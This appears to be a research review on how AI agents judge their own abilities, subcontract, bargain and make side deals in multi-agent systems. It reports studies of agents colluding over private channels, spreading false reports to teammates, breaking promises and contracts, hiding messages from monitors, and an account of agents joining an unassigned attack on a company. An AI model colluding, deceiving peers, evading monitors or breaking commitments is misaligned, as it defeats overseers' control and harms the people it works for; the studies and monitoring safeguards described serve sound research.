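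The delegating models in this test were in the same position as an agent looking for a subcontractor, so the results apply to side deals as much as to coordinators. A coordinator has one more option, which is to replace a model's judgement with a statistical forecast. *Agent psychometrics* (2026) estimates an ability $\theta$ for each combination of a model and its surrounding software, and a difficulty $b$ for each coding task. A logistic curve turns the two into a chance of success:

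$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\theta - b)}}.$$

The method gives useful forecasts even for tasks and combinations outside the data used to fit it. However, it estimates difficulty partly from the task's tests and reference solution. A coordinator assigning new work wouldn't have the solution yet, so its forecasts would probably be worse.

### What agents know about their own chances

In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) had three models attempt 100 difficult programming tasks. A second agent using the same model then read the finished work, without being able to run it, and estimated the chance that it was correct.

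| Model | Average estimate | Actual success |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Codex | 73% | 35% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77% | 22% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 61% | 27% |

The errors were mostly overestimates. Across all the methods tested, 62 percent of the estimates for failed tasks were at least 70 percent, while only 11 percent of those for successful tasks were below 30 percent.

An overconfident agent could still be useful if it gave higher estimates to the tasks it would solve. Researchers measure this with the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen success received a higher estimate than a randomly chosen failure, so random guessing scores 0.5. When agents explored the code before any work began, GPT scored 0.62, Claude 0.64 and Gemini 0.53. Agents that saw the finished work scored slightly lower, but differences this small could be due to chance.

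Agents' estimates partway through a task are evidence about whether they learn things the coordinator can't know. Claude's average estimate of its chance of success fell from 58 percent a quarter of the way through to 17 percent at three quarters, but it fell slightly more on tasks that Claude went on to solve. GPT's estimates also fell, and the drop was equally uninformative. Only Gemini got better at telling success from failure, with its score rising from 0.49 to 0.64. Agents halfway through a task may still know how much effort it will take, but this experiment didn't measure that.

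Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, found the same overconfidence in older models on 1,140 short Python tasks. Most models were better than chance at predicting which tasks they would solve. Newer Claude models were less overconfident than older ones, but the GPT and Llama families showed no such trend.

Models aren't reliable judges of each other either. In the study by Kaddour and colleagues, GPT rated its own work 23 points higher than other models' work, while Gemini rated GPT's work 19 points higher than its own. All the ratings were too high. Before the work began, the three models made the same prediction about whether an attempt would succeed on 87 percent of the tasks, but only 13 percent of those shared predictions were right. Asking a second model therefore helps little when both are optimistic about the same tasks.

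Asking the reviewer to look for bugs helped, lowering the estimates by up to 15 points. For Gemini and Claude, the estimates fell more on faulty work than on correct work, but the sample was too small to be sure of this difference.

### Whether a model has private knowledge of itself

Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, tested whether a model's predictions about itself contain anything an outsider couldn't have guessed. Their models included GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5. In the part of the study that measured ability, each model predicted how its results would vary across subjects, and the researchers compared several sources of prediction:

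| Source of the prediction | Correlation with the model's results |
|---|---|
| The model, given only a description | 0.06 |
| The model, shown the exact questions | 0.43 |
| The model, asked about capable AI agents in general | 0.40 |
| Other models' predictions about themselves, averaged | 0.62 |
| Other models' actual results, averaged | 0.83 |

Other models' results were the best predictor of where a model would do well. The same subjects were mostly hard for all the models, and only about 4 percent of the measurable variation was specific to one model, so a model could have little private knowledge of where it would do well.

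This also limits what a swap could achieve. Write agent $i$'s cost for task $j$ as

$$c_{ij} = a_i + d_j + e_{ij},$$

where $a_i$ reflects the agent's general level, $d_j$ the task's difficulty for everyone, and $e_{ij}$ whatever is peculiar to that agent on that task. If agents $i$ and $k$ swap tasks $j$ and $l$, the joint gain is

$$G = e_{ij} + e_{kl} - e_{il} - e_{kj}.$$

In a swap, general ability and shared difficulty cancel out, so models with nearly the same relative strengths and weaknesses gain little from swapping, even if one is stronger overall. A subcontract moves only one task, so its gain also includes $a_i - a_k$, and handing work to a generally better agent can still be worthwhile. However, exam subjects are only a rough guide to agents' work, and agents that have read different files may differ much more.

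Some evidence does point to private knowledge. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) replaced models' explanations of their own answers with explanations by other models that had given the same answers. The original explanations were more helpful for predicting the models' behaviour, even when the replacements came from stronger models. But a model could know its reasons without knowing how likely it is to succeed. *Masked by Consensus* (2026) looked for knowledge of likely success in models' internal activity. When a model's own activity predicted its correctness better than another model's activity did, that model was also good at predicting its peers' correctness. This suggests that it was simply better at recognising hard questions.

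Models also misjudge their own limits. *The Self-Execution Benchmark* (2025) asked them to write a multiple-choice question they would probably get wrong, and nearly all wrote one they could clearly answer. In *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs* (2025), models could answer a question or pass it to a teammate, a choice close to subcontracting. One model made a choice that contradicted its own reasoning. Another response gave a more sensible reason for passing a question on, which was to find out how good the teammate was. Models may not act on what they say about their peers, either. *Do Multi-Agent LLMs Explore Each Other?* (2026) cites work by Buyl and colleagues in which the trust models expressed in each other weakly matched their behaviour or even contradicted it.

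### What overconfidence does to a subcontract

Suppose Claude Opus 4.5 has a task worth 10 if done successfully, and the success rates measured by Kaddour and colleagues apply. Ignoring effort, the task is worth 2.7 on average if Claude does it, 3.5 if GPT does and 2.2 if Gemini does. Claude should pass it to GPT, for a joint gain of 0.8.

By its own estimate, however, Claude's attempt is worth 6.1. If Claude knows GPT's true success rate but not its own, it will keep the task. If it accepts every model's estimate of itself, it will choose Gemini, expecting to gain 1.6 but losing 0.5. Equal overconfidence on both sides would have cancelled out, but here the model with the lowest success rate gave itself the highest estimate. With only three models, this may be a coincidence. The example still shows why a client that can't check contractors' claims may do worse by subcontracting than by doing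 the work itself.

Contractors make the opposite mistake and accept too much work. Suppose a task costs GPT 1 unit and pays a fee only if GPT succeeds. GPT's chance of success is 0.35, so its critical value (cost divided by chance of success) is 1/0.35 = 2.86. But GPT estimates its chance at 0.73, which gives a critical value of only 1/0.73 = 1.37. At a fee of 2, it expects a profit of 0.46 but loses 0.30 on average.

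Overconfidence also makes a deposit a less reliable way for an able agent to prove itself to a client. In the earlier example, with a deposit of 2 and a payment of 8.5 on success, a weak agent with a 30 percent chance of success would do better with its other work, worth 1. But it would put down the deposit if it believed its chance was above (2 + 1)/8.5, or about 35 percent. Agents that overrate their chances by 30 points or more would therefore put down the deposit whether they were able or not.

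Barkan and colleagues observed something similar in an experiment with work contracts. They offered models nine contracts in a row, each paying \$1 for success and costing \$1 for failure. They chose tasks that a model had a 50 percent chance of solving. On average, a model that judged its own ability perfectly would earn 50 cents per contract, and a model that accepted every contract would earn nothing.

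The models made roughly rational decisions given their estimates, but the estimates were too high. GPT-4.1 hardly changed its behaviour after failures, and its profit stayed near zero. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was accepting about half the contracts by the fifth offer, and its profit rose. It became more cautious but no better at telling which tasks it could solve. A newly started subagent has no such experience, so it is likely to accept too many tasks at first.

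A coordinator with records of past results can correct part of this. Kaddour and colleagues found that rescaling GPT's estimates to fit its actual results reduced the average gap between confidence and success from 0.42 to 0.01. But rescaling doesn't change the order of the estimates, so the coordinator would know how often GPT fails but have little idea which tasks it will fail at.

### Markets in which agents hire each other

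If agents can't judge ability in advance, a public record might do it for them. Chiu, Zhang and van der Schaar (2026), in *When AI Agents Compete for Jobs*, built AI-Work, a simulated freelance platform. In each round, an agent either bids for jobs or trains one of its skills. Nobody can see an agent's skills, but everyone can see its rating for each type of job:

$$R = \frac{r + W a}{r + s + W}.$$

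Here $r$ and $s$ are the totals of the agent's good and bad performance, with recent jobs counting more. The community average $a$ has weight $W$, so a newcomer's rating starts at $a$.

The platform ranks bids by $R^{0.6}\,(b/p)^{0.4}$, where $b$ is the client's budget and $p$ is the bid, and adds some noise. Eight language models competed over 100 rounds with two simple programs that followed fixed rules. These were some of the results:

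| Agent | Share of the market | Average rating (out of 5) | Average winning bid (share of budget) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 15.0% | 3.34 | 55% |
| GPT-5 | 14.2% | 2.80 | 74% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 10.9% | 3.36 | 73% |
| "Greedy" program | 5.2% | 3.33 | 80% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 3.7% | 2.68 | 86% |

Ratings and market share were only weakly related across the ten competitors, with a rank correlation of about 0.25. GPT-5 did nearly as well as the leader despite having one of the lowest ratings, while the Greedy program had one of the highest and won little work. Price explains part of this. Under the platform's formula, a bid of 55 percent of the budget beats one of 87 percent unless the more expensive agent's rating is at least 36 percent higher.

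This is weak evidence about whether reputation can separate able agents from weak ones. In the main experiments, the simulation drew each job's quality from the agent's hidden skill number, so GPT-5's real ability to do the work did not affect the results. The agents differed in how they bid and trained. Better self-assessment helped them compete. Chiu and colleagues found that prompting agents to compare their rating with their actual competitiveness raised their average market share from 10.2 to 14.8 percent.

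Liu, Shang and Jin (2026) used real tasks in *Diagon*. Their 25 agents ran on five small models and covered five specialities, such as coding and data analysis. No agent could do its own tasks, so each had to hire another. Contractors submitted sealed bids, each with a short proposal. The client chose one, inspected the result and decided how much to pay, with a minimum of half the bid. Every six rounds, the poorest agent left the market and the richest was copied.

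When the agents traded, each completed task produced 1.58 times as much value, after computing costs, as when they did their own tasks. The agents drew tasks from a common pool, so this is a gain over an assignment that ignored their specialities. A competent coordinator might have achieved it too. Each contract also had to cover ten pieces of similar work, because with a single piece, the tokens that the agents spent on bidding, choosing and evaluating made the contract unprofitable. This supports Coase's point that bargaining has to cost less than it gains.

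Clients recognised excellent work and obvious failures but were poor at judging work in between. For work that scored above 0 but below 0.5 out of 1, the correlation between quality and payment was only 0.16. Clients also underpaid for 14 percent of adequate work. A contractor's reputation was the share of its bids that clients had paid, so it reflected both the quality of its work and the fairness and judgement of its clients. Agents with a better record of paying others ended up richer, with a correlation of 0.44, but that record doesn't measure their skill at the tasks.

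Liu and colleagues tried two changes that might have helped to identify good agents, but neither did. When they revealed which model each agent ran on, agents traded mainly within their own model family, and neither quality nor wealth improved as expected. When the researchers replaced agents six times as fast, the quality of the work fell. So neither market provides good evidence that reputation separates able agents from weak ones.

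### Bargaining with private information

In *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, Liang and Xu (2026) studied bargaining between a seller that makes a product for 30 a unit and a buyer that resells it for 60. The buyer knows whether demand will average 80 units or 40, but the seller considers the two equally likely. The buyer and seller take turns proposing a quantity and a total payment for up to ten rounds. Liang and Xu compared how nine models bargained with the theoretical equilibrium, in which each side bargains as well as it can given what it knows. The full study covers 9,840 negotiations, and the main results come from 2,160 in which each model bargained with a copy of itself.

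The agents reached a deal 98.9 percent of the time and achieved 95.4 percent of the possible gain before any cost of delay. But they took 2.98 rounds on average, compared with 1.25 in equilibrium. Each extra round reduced each side's gain by 10 to 60 percent, depending on its assigned patience. After this reduction, the agents kept 66.2 percent of the possible gain, while equilibrium play would have kept 96.4 percent. Liang and Xu treat the reduction as a stress test. A round between language models takes seconds, so the real loss would often be much smaller.

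Some of the delay came from sellers that didn't use their offers to learn about demand. In equilibrium, a seller's opening offer separates the two types of buyer, because one accepts and the other makes a counteroffer. The models' opening offers averaged 60.5 units, about halfway between high and low demand. Buyers behaved more strategically. Those with low demand often tried to signal it, and some with high demand pretended to have low demand.

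The agents had instructions to refuse any deal that would lose them money, but the weakest tier of models accepted such deals in 19.2 percent of negotiations, compared with 0.6 percent for the middle tier and zero for the strongest. Most of the failures came from GPT-4o-mini and Qwen2.5-14B, two older models that don't reason before answering. In about four out of five cases, a buyer agreed to pay more than it could expect to earn. A program could catch many of these mistakes by checking each deal against the agent's own figures.

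The high agreement rate is weaker evidence about task swaps than it seems. Both sides know that some deal is worthwhile, and hidden demand affects only its size and price, so Myerson and Satterthwaite's theorem doesn't apply. *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (2026) comes closer to the theorem's conditions because its buyers and sellers each keep their price limits secret. It finds that even the strongest agents miss some of the gains from trade.

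The models also divided the gain more evenly than theory predicts. When the seller was much more patient, theory predicted that buyers would get about 13 percent of the gain, but they got 40 percent. When the buyer was more patient, the prediction was about 91 percent, but buyers got 71 percent. A habit of splitting the difference might help agents agree on a side payment, since it leaves less to haggle over, but it wouldn't help them judge whether the swap is a good one.

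### Whether peers or coordinators know more

Coordinators have the advantage in judging general ability if they keep records and use them. Other models' results predicted a model's strengths far better than its own account of them did. In *CADMAS-CTX* (2026), a delegation system in which each agent keeps its own record of its peers, an agent that often coordinates builds up an accurate record, but the others have too little experience to judge. Without such records, models in DecisionBench that saw only their peers' names did little better than chance.

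Agents may still know better than the coordinator how much effort their next task would take. The experiments measured success much more than effort, so this part of the case for side deals is largely untested. It would make sense to let agents report or trade on effort while the coordinator judges quality from its own records.

Of these results, the exact gaps between confidence and success will go out of date soonest. If a model always predicts 75 percent and its real success rate climbs from 35 to 75 percent, it becomes well calibrated without getting any better at judging its own ability. The arithmetic mistakes and accepted losing deals come mostly from weaker models, and simple programs can prevent many of them. Poor self-knowledge may last longer. Blandfort and Pawar found that the self-reports of the frontier models they tested in 2026 were no more accurate than those of smaller models,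 although understanding of AI assistants in general did improve with scale.

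## Whether AI agents make side arrangements and keep them

Agents that misjudge their own abilities may still make side deals if they get the chance. In *COLOSSEUM*, Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues (2026) tested this by giving two members of an AI team a private channel and comparing the team's behaviour with and without it.

### Two agents with a private channel

The agents in each team share a goal. They exchange messages for several rounds, and then each commits to its own part of the work.

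In the software task, each agent claims one ticket from a shared list or skips. The team scores points for every ticket claimed, with more for urgent ones, and loses points for effort and for duplicate claims. Effort depends on how well the ticket fits the agent's skills, which only that agent knows. In the hospital task, most agents run departments such as radiology or surgery and schedule patients who must pass through several departments in order. Another agent, the provisioner, holds supplies and can send them where they are needed. The team earns up to 1,000 points for each patient who completes treatment and loses 300 whenever a department lacks the supplies for a step. In the meeting task, agents choose time slots for people with private commitments and try to maximize attendance.

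No coordinator assigns the tickets, so even the open discussion resembles bargaining. In one transcript, an agent called Gillian could review some code for 1.12 units of effort or test it for 1.57, while Stefania would need 1.75 for the review or 2.45 for the testing. Stefania suggested that Gillian take the review, because Gillian could do it with less effort. If Stefania then does the testing, the two jobs take 3.57 units in total, but they would take only 3.32 if the agents swapped jobs. The two agents had told each other truthfully how much effort each job would take them, and they were still about to make the same mistake that the coordinator made with tasks X and Y.

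Nakamura and colleagues measure collusion in two ways. One uses regret, which is how far a result falls short of the best one available. For the whole team, this is the gap between its score and that of the best joint plan. For a single agent, it is how much more the agent could have earned by changing only its own choice. The pair's advantage is

$$\text{average regret of the other agents} - \text{average regret of the pair},$$

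so it rises when the pair does better for itself or the others do worse. The other measure is a score from 0 to 5 by a model, GPT-5.4, that reads the messages and looks for signs of collusion. Three people scored 36 of the same transcripts, and the model agreed with their consensus about as well as a single person did.

The main test covered 19 models. In one version, two randomly chosen agents got a private channel, and nothing in their instructions suggested colluding. In the other, the instructions also told the pair to maximise its own joint reward. The table compares both with teams that had only a public channel.

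| | Pair's advantage rose | Judge's score rose by 1 or more |
|---|---|---|
| Private channel only | 11 of 19 models | 2 of 19 models |
| Private channel and instruction to favour the pair | 15 of 19 models | 15 of 19 models |

A rise in 11 of 19 models is close to what chance would produce. If a private channel made no difference and each model's advantage were equally likely to rise or fall, at least 11 would rise about 32 percent of the time, and at least 15 about 1 percent of the time.

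The averages support the same conclusion. Without the instruction, the pair's advantage rose by 0.31 (95 percent confidence interval −0.52 to 1.19), so there may have been no effect. The judge's score rose by 0.51 (interval 0.35 to 0.71), which is unlikely to be chance. A private channel therefore changed what the agents wrote, but there is no good evidence that it generally changed what they did. GPT-4.1 mini may be an exception, since its advantage rose by 2.18 over 50 runs. But Nakamura and colleagues picked it for this longer test because it had stood out in the shorter one, and the interval from the longer test only just excluded zero.

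Some of the messages look harmless too. Nakamura and colleagues give an example of unprompted collusion in which an agent tells its partner which job it is claiming, suggests another for the partner and proposes that they avoid duplicates. This side arrangement serves the team's goal, so "collusion" seems too strong a word.

The private channel also let the pair communicate more, and Nakamura and colleagues acknowledge that they can't fully separate this from the effect of secrecy. Two agents that exchange extra messages may coordinate better whether or not anyone else can read them. A comparison with a second channel open to the whole team would help separate the two effects.

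Agents can go much further without an experimenter's help. Greenblatt (2026) reports in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that in July 2026 about 1,200 OpenAI agents with separate tasks began cooperating on work that nobody had assigned, and that hundreds of them joined an attack on the AI company Hugging Face.

### Collusion on paper

Agents that plan to collude often fail to act on the plan, which Nakamura and colleagues call "collusion on paper". This was clear in teams running on Kimi K2, an open-weight Chinese model, where the colluding pair discussed how to favour itself but then chose tickets that brought it little advantage.

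Nakamura and colleagues let the colluding pair choose first to test whether the pair had gained little because other agents had already taken the good tickets. The pair still gained little, and didn't take better choices that were available.

Simply asking agents to maximise their pair's joint reward gave the pair a larger advantage than detailed instructions to deceive and manipulate the rest of the team. When agents tried to win others over by claiming authority or offering favours, they sometimes did worse than without any persuasion, because both members of the pair went for the same ticket. These models evidently find it easier to plan a side deal than to work out which one would benefit them.

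A coordinator that reads only the messages will therefore raise some false alarms. It may also miss pairs that gain an advantage without writing anything suspicious. Across the 19 models, the two measures had a weak negative correlation that could easily be due to chance, so neither can replace the other.

### Agents that control resources

How much a group can achieve depends on its members. In the hospital task, Nakamura and colleagues instructed some groups to favour themselves and other groups to damage the team's result. Regret here ranges from 0 to 1.

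Colluding groups that included the provisioner had low average regret themselves, between 0.02 and 0.08, while the team's overall regret stayed between 0.04 and 0.09, about the same as without collusion. A coordinator that watches only overall regret would see nothing unusual, though the collusion also did little harm by that measure. When such a group tried to do damage, overall regret rose to between 0.16 and 0.3.

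Groups containing only departments had fewer options. When they tried to favour themselves without harming the total, their own regret was 0.2 to 0.32. GPT models trying to do damage raised overall regret to 0.13–0.2, while Kimi K2 raised it to only 0.07. So it makes sense to watch most closely the agents that hand out budgets, supplies or access.

### Two safeguards

Nakamura and colleagues tested two ways to limit collusion. In one, a monitoring model read the agents' private messages and reported agreements about tasks on the public channel. Over 40 paired runs with agents instructed to collude, this cut the colluding pair's advantage from 3.80 to 0.42, though the confidence interval for the reduction was wide (0.71 to 6.06).

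The monitor was instructed to flag any private agreement about who would take or avoid which tasks, regardless of its effect on others. It would therefore flag even a swap that corrects a bad assignment. The agents could still propose that swap in public, so the main loss is the time others spend reading about it. A bigger limitation is that the monitor has to know about the channel and understand what the agents write there. Nakamura and colleagues note that agents could also hide messages inside ordinary public ones.

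The other safeguard is to let agents check claims. In the meeting task, colluding agents spread a false report that someone was unavailable all week. When every agent could see a reliable record of that person's calendar, the number that believed the report fell from 8 in 40 to none. The colluders sent about as many false messages as before, so the improvement came from the record. But a coordinator rarely has a record as reliable as a calendar to show how much effort a new task will take, which is what agents would be most likely to lie about.

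### Promises that nothing enforces

Many side arrangements require trust because one agent delivers first, as when A takes over B's task today and B promises to return the favour later. Two agents don't need this trust if they both gain from a swap at the same moment.

Language models often break their promises to other agents. *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (2026) found that frontier models readily broke public announcements out of self-interest in one-off games where nothing enforced them. *When Agents Lie* (2026) used repeated games in which agents wrote a private plan, announced what they would do and then acted. In the conditions with the most deception, over 90 percent of the broken announcements contradicted the agent's private plan, so anyone who could read the plans could have predicted these breaches.

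A written contract doesn't by itself make agents keep a deal. In *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language* (2026), GPT-5.6-Sol earned more as a customer than any other model, but it was the first to break the contract in 90 percent of its games. It usually received all the goods and then withheld the final payment. This is sensible for a selfish agent, because by then the supplier has nothing left to withhold. Agents broke contracts that were easy to fulfil about as readily as hard ones, so difficulty doesn't explain the breaches.

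The same agents punished others for defecting in at least 89.5 percent of the relevant games. An agreement may therefore last while both sides still have something to lose. Splitting the price into smaller instalments would leave less to withhold at the end, though an agent could still withhold the last instalment.

An agent may also drop a promise because a bystander tells it to. According to *Who May Release an Agent's Promise?* (2026), larger models, and those that reason before answering, abandon a promise when anyone directly tells them to. Smaller models keep promises even after the other party has released them. Agents do better when they have an explicit rule about who may release a promise and their own record of outstanding promises. Without these, a coordinator could end a hidden deal with a single message, but a rival agent could also end a useful one that way.

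### Formal contracts among learning agents

Researchers had studied enforceable deals before language models became common as agents. Christoffersen, Haupt and Hadfield-Menell (2022), in *Get It in Writing*, let simulated agents that learn by trial and error sign contracts that move reward from one to another. Their simplest example is a prisoner's dilemma with these payoffs, the row player's first:

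| | Cooperate | Defect |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | −1, −1 | −3, 0 |
| Defect | 0, −3 | −2, −2 |

Without a contract, each agent does better by defecting, whatever the other does, so both end up with −2. Suppose they sign a contract under which a defector pays the other agent 1.5. A lone defector then gets 0 − 1.5 = −1.5, and the other agent gets −3 + 1.5 = −1.5. If the other agent cooperates, cooperating now gives −1 and defecting gives −1.5; if the other defects, cooperating gives −1.5 and defecting gives −2. Both agents therefore cooperate and get −1 each. This is better than the −2 they get without a contract, so both are willing to sign.

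Christoffersen and colleagues prove that this works in general if everyone can observe the state of the game and the agents can write detailed enough contracts. When one agent proposes a contract and any other can veto it, every equilibrium in which agents make only credible threats has the highest possible total reward. However, the proposer keeps the whole gain, because it only has to offer the others what they would get without a deal. The result can fail if two or more agents can make proposals, because an agent may behave badly beforehand to improve its bargaining position. Jackson and Wilkie found a related weakness when players could make binding promises separately.

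In the experiments, groups of two, four or eight agents played several games. In one game, agents earned reward by eating apples, which grew only if some agents cleaned a nearby river. Cleaning earned no reward, and agents that learned separately mostly neglected the river. Contracts let agents transfer reward to each other for every piece of waste removed, and the group's total reward rose sharply.

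In most of the complex games, agents with contracts did at least as well as a central controller that learned to maximise the total reward, and often much better. The controller had to learn over every combination of the agents' actions, and the number of combinations grows very quickly with the size of the group. The results support the view that side deals can improve on a coordinator's plan. But the simulation made payment automatic, so no agent could break a contract, and the researchers designed the types of contract by hand.

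### Contracts that language models negotiate

*Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (Wyse, Bustos and colleagues, 2026) tests whether language models can write useful contracts themselves. Its benchmark, CT-Bench, is a game in which two players, Red and Blue, cross a four-by-four board of coloured squares. To enter a square, a player must give up a chip of that colour. Each player starts with 14 chips of its own colour and two green ones for neutral squares. Reaching the far corner earns 20 points, and each chip left over is worth 5.

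On 20 boards, both players can reach the goal alone. On another 20, neither can, and each needs two chips from the other. On the remaining 40, the asymmetric boards, Red can finish alone but Blue needs Red's help. In the main version, players can't hand over chips in advance. A player can only promise to use its own chips for some of its partner's later moves, and it may break that promise.

Before play starts, the players can negotiate one of three kinds of contract, depending on the experiment:

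- A coded tile contract lists who will pay for which squares, and a program makes the payments automatically. A player that runs out of the chips it owes gets a score of zero.
- A plain-language tile contract covers the same kind of deal but consists of the negotiation itself. A judge model rereads it at each move and decides whether it applies.
- A points contract commits a player to give the other up to 20 points after reaching the goal.

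Each of six models played against a copy of itself on all 80 boards. The table shows the share of promises each model broke without a contract and the two players' total score as a share of the maximum.

| Model | Promises broken | No contract | Points contract | Coded tile contract | Plain-language contract |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 23% | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.88 | 0.76 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1% | 0.91 | 0.89 | 0.93 | 0.79 |
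| Llama 4 Maverick | 13% | 0.97 | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.77 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 53% | 0.84 | 0.85 | 0.83 | 0.80 |
| Qwen3 235B | 39% | 0.66 | 0.69 | 0.90 | 0.81 |
| Qwen3 30B | 94% | 0.52 | 0.53 | 0.82 | 0.60 |
| Average | 32% | 0.77 | 0.78 | 0.89 | 0.75 |

Coded tile contracts raised the average score from 0.77 to 0.89. Nearly all of the improvement came from the three models that had done worst without a contract, while the others had less room to improve. Broken promises weren't the only thing lowering scores without a contract, since GPT-4.1 kept 77 percent of its promises but still scored only 0.72.

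Enforcement matters most when one side has to wait. In another version of the game, where players could exchange chips on the spot, their average score was 0.81 without a contract and 0.84 with a coded tile contract, a gain of 0.03 instead of 0.12.

Plain-language contracts lowered the scores of the two models that had done best without a contract. Only 3 of the judge's 1,155 approvals were wrong, so its errors don't explain the drop. In games where each player needed two chips from the other, both kinds of contract covered only about 1.3 squares per player, so the players had to arrange the rest during the game. They proposed 3.0 further deals per game with a coded contract but only 1.4 with a plain-language one. They often turned down a deal, saying they already had a contract. Both players reached the goal in 79 percent of these games with a coded contract, 61 percent without a contract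 and 46 percent with a plain-language one.

### When one side doesn't need the other

The models had the most trouble finding deals that benefited both players when the board was asymmetric. Suppose Blue needs one chip from Red. Red can finish alone with 70 points, while Blue would get nothing. If Red uses a chip to cover one of Blue's moves, Red drops to 65 points and Blue finishes with 75, a joint gain of 70 points. Under a points contract, Blue could promise Red anything above 5 and up to 20 points, and both would be better off.

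On asymmetric boards, both players beat what they could have earned alone in only 6 to 10 percent of games with contracts, and in none without them. Coded tile contracts raised Blue's average score by 68 percent but did not significantly raise Red's. In about half of these contracts, each player agreed to pay for the same number of squares, although Red could have asked for more. By contrast, in 39 percent of points contracts on these boards, only one player was due to receive anything.

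Wyse and colleagues had GPT-4.1 negotiate points contracts with and without a view of the other player's position and chips. Red, the stronger player, bargained harder when it knew how strong it was. It netted 12.9 points when both players could see each other's situation, but 5.1 when neither could. Hidden information can thus protect a weaker agent in a negotiation, even though it makes some worthwhile deals harder to find.

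A player can also stop needing its partner partway through the game. On some boards, this happens when one player controls the squares next to the goal and has secured its own route. Players in this position broke 30 percent of their promises about those squares. A points contract reduced this to 21 percent by giving them a reason to want their partner to finish.

These six models are well behind today's best, most ran only once per board, and each played only against itself. Stronger models may find better deals on asymmetric boards, but the results of *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language* suggest that they won't necessarily be more likely to keep them.

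### What can hold an agreement together

A program that makes payments automatically can enforce agreements from outside, and so can a mediator that acts for the agents that hand it their decisions. The mediator announces in advance how it will act, for example that it will cooperate only if every agent has handed over its decision. Agents can also enforce agreements themselves through repeated dealings or reputation.

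In *CoopEval*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared these methods in four games where each player gains by defecting but all do better if everyone cooperates. They proved that repeated play, mediators, contracts and a sufficiently detailed reputation system can each support full cooperation among selfish agents. They also tested the methods with six model configurations, in every combination, and told each agent to maximise its own points. In the table, 0 is the result if everyone defects and 1 is the result if everyone cooperates.

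| Method | Average result | After stronger models replace weaker ones |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Reputation, with changing partners | 0.23 to 0.32 | not tested |
| Repeated play with the same partner | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| Mediator | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Payment contract | 0.80 | 1.00 |

The last column comes from a simulation in which users gradually switch to the models that earn the most. Without enforcement, this switching eliminates the little cooperation there was, but when there is enforcement, the models that handle agreements badly are the ones that disappear.

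Repeated dealing works only if the agents expect to meet again. Suppose A and B take turns needing help, and each favour costs the helper 2 and saves the other 6, as in the swap of X and Y. After each favour, there is a probability $\delta$ that they will meet again with the roles reversed. If both keep helping, the agent whose turn it is to help can expect

$$-2 + 6\delta - 2\delta^2 + 6\delta^3 - \dots = \frac{6\delta - 2}{1 - \delta^2}.$$

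If an agent refuses to help and the exchange of favours ends, it gets 0. Helping is therefore worthwhile if $\delta$ is at least 1/3. Two long-lived agents on the same project could easily meet this condition. A subagent that ends with its task has a $\delta$ of zero, so it has no selfish reason to do a favour now in return for one later.

In theory, reputation can sustain cooperation without repeated meetings, but it did poorly in the experiment. Agents cooperated slightly less when they could also see how their partner's earlier partners had behaved. They also cooperated less with a partner that had cooperated in the last round than with a newcomer with no history.

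Copies of one model may have another reason to cooperate, because each may expect the other to reason as it does. In the prisoner's dilemma that Tewolde and colleagues use, each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 3 and the other gets nothing. An agent that believes its copy will make the same choice with probability $q$ expects $2q$ from cooperating and $q + 3(1-q)$ from defecting. By this reasoning, cooperating is better when $q$ exceeds 3/4. Philosophers disagree about whether the reasoning is sound, since one agent's choice doesn't cause the other's.

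In practice, a shared origin hasn't been enough to make agents cooperate. All the modern models that Tewolde and colleagues tested nearly always defected when nothing enforced cooperation. In CT-Bench, every player faced a copy of itself, and Qwen3 30B still broke 94 percent of its promises. The players had different positions on the board, which may have weakened any sense that they faced the same choice. A worker and its reviewer similarly have different roles.

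Agents that can read each other's code can also make their cooperation depend on it. In 2004, Moshe Tennenholtz described programs that compare their own text with the other player's. A simple version cooperates if the two texts are identical and defects if they aren't. Two such programs cooperate even if they meet only once, and an agent that submits a different program gets a payoff of 1 instead of 2. However, even a harmless difference in wording makes both programs defect. A language model can't easily predict another model's behaviour by reading its billions of parameters, but two agents could use short scripts to carry out a particular deal. They would still need proof that those scripts are the ones that will run.

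In a closed system, such proof, automatic payments and mediation would usually have to come from the coordinator's own software. The coordinator can therefore enforce the side deals it approves of, while the others depend on the agents' promises. It has less control over agents from outside companies, which may have accounts and contracts elsewhere. Agents that meet often also have an incentive to cooperate, which the coordinator can remove only by mixing the teams or starting new agents.

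### Whether groups of agents stay together

Larger groups need agreements that none of their members want to leave. In *Coalition Formation in LLM Agent Networks*, Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) had six agents divide themselves into groups to answer questions on mathematics, facts and logic. The researchers called a division stable if no agent preferred to join another group or work alone.

The share of divisions that were stable depended heavily on how the researchers asked agents about their preferences. It was 41.8 percent with a plain question, 58.4 percent with a general request to reason step by step, and 73.2 percent when the prompt had agents compare the groups' skills, likely results and coordination costs. With that last prompt, the share fell from 82.3 percent for four agents to 57.2 percent for ten.

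Guo and colleagues attribute the improvement mainly to consistency. An agent that gives a different answer each time may leave a group and then want to return. Agents gave the same answer to a repeated question 64 percent of the time with the plain prompt and 86 percent with the detailed one. Even then, if an agent has an 86 percent chance of repeating each of five close decisions, it will repeat all five only 47 percent of the time.

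But stability in this experiment doesn't mean that the groups were worth joining. Guo and colleagues value a group $S$ of $k$ agents at

$$v(S) = \text{average of the group's best score in each subject} - 0.15\,k^{1.3},$$

and divide this equally among its members. By this formula, every agent should work alone. The weakest would get about 0.51 that way, while no pair could give its members more than about 0.20 each, and larger groups would do even worse. The agents nevertheless formed groups that averaged about two members, and usually said that they wanted to stay. The models date from 2024, and newer ones may be more consistent. If they are consistently wrong about what a group is worth, however, they will only be more reliable in keeping to bad arrangements.

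## Rules for handing on tasks and budgets in working systems

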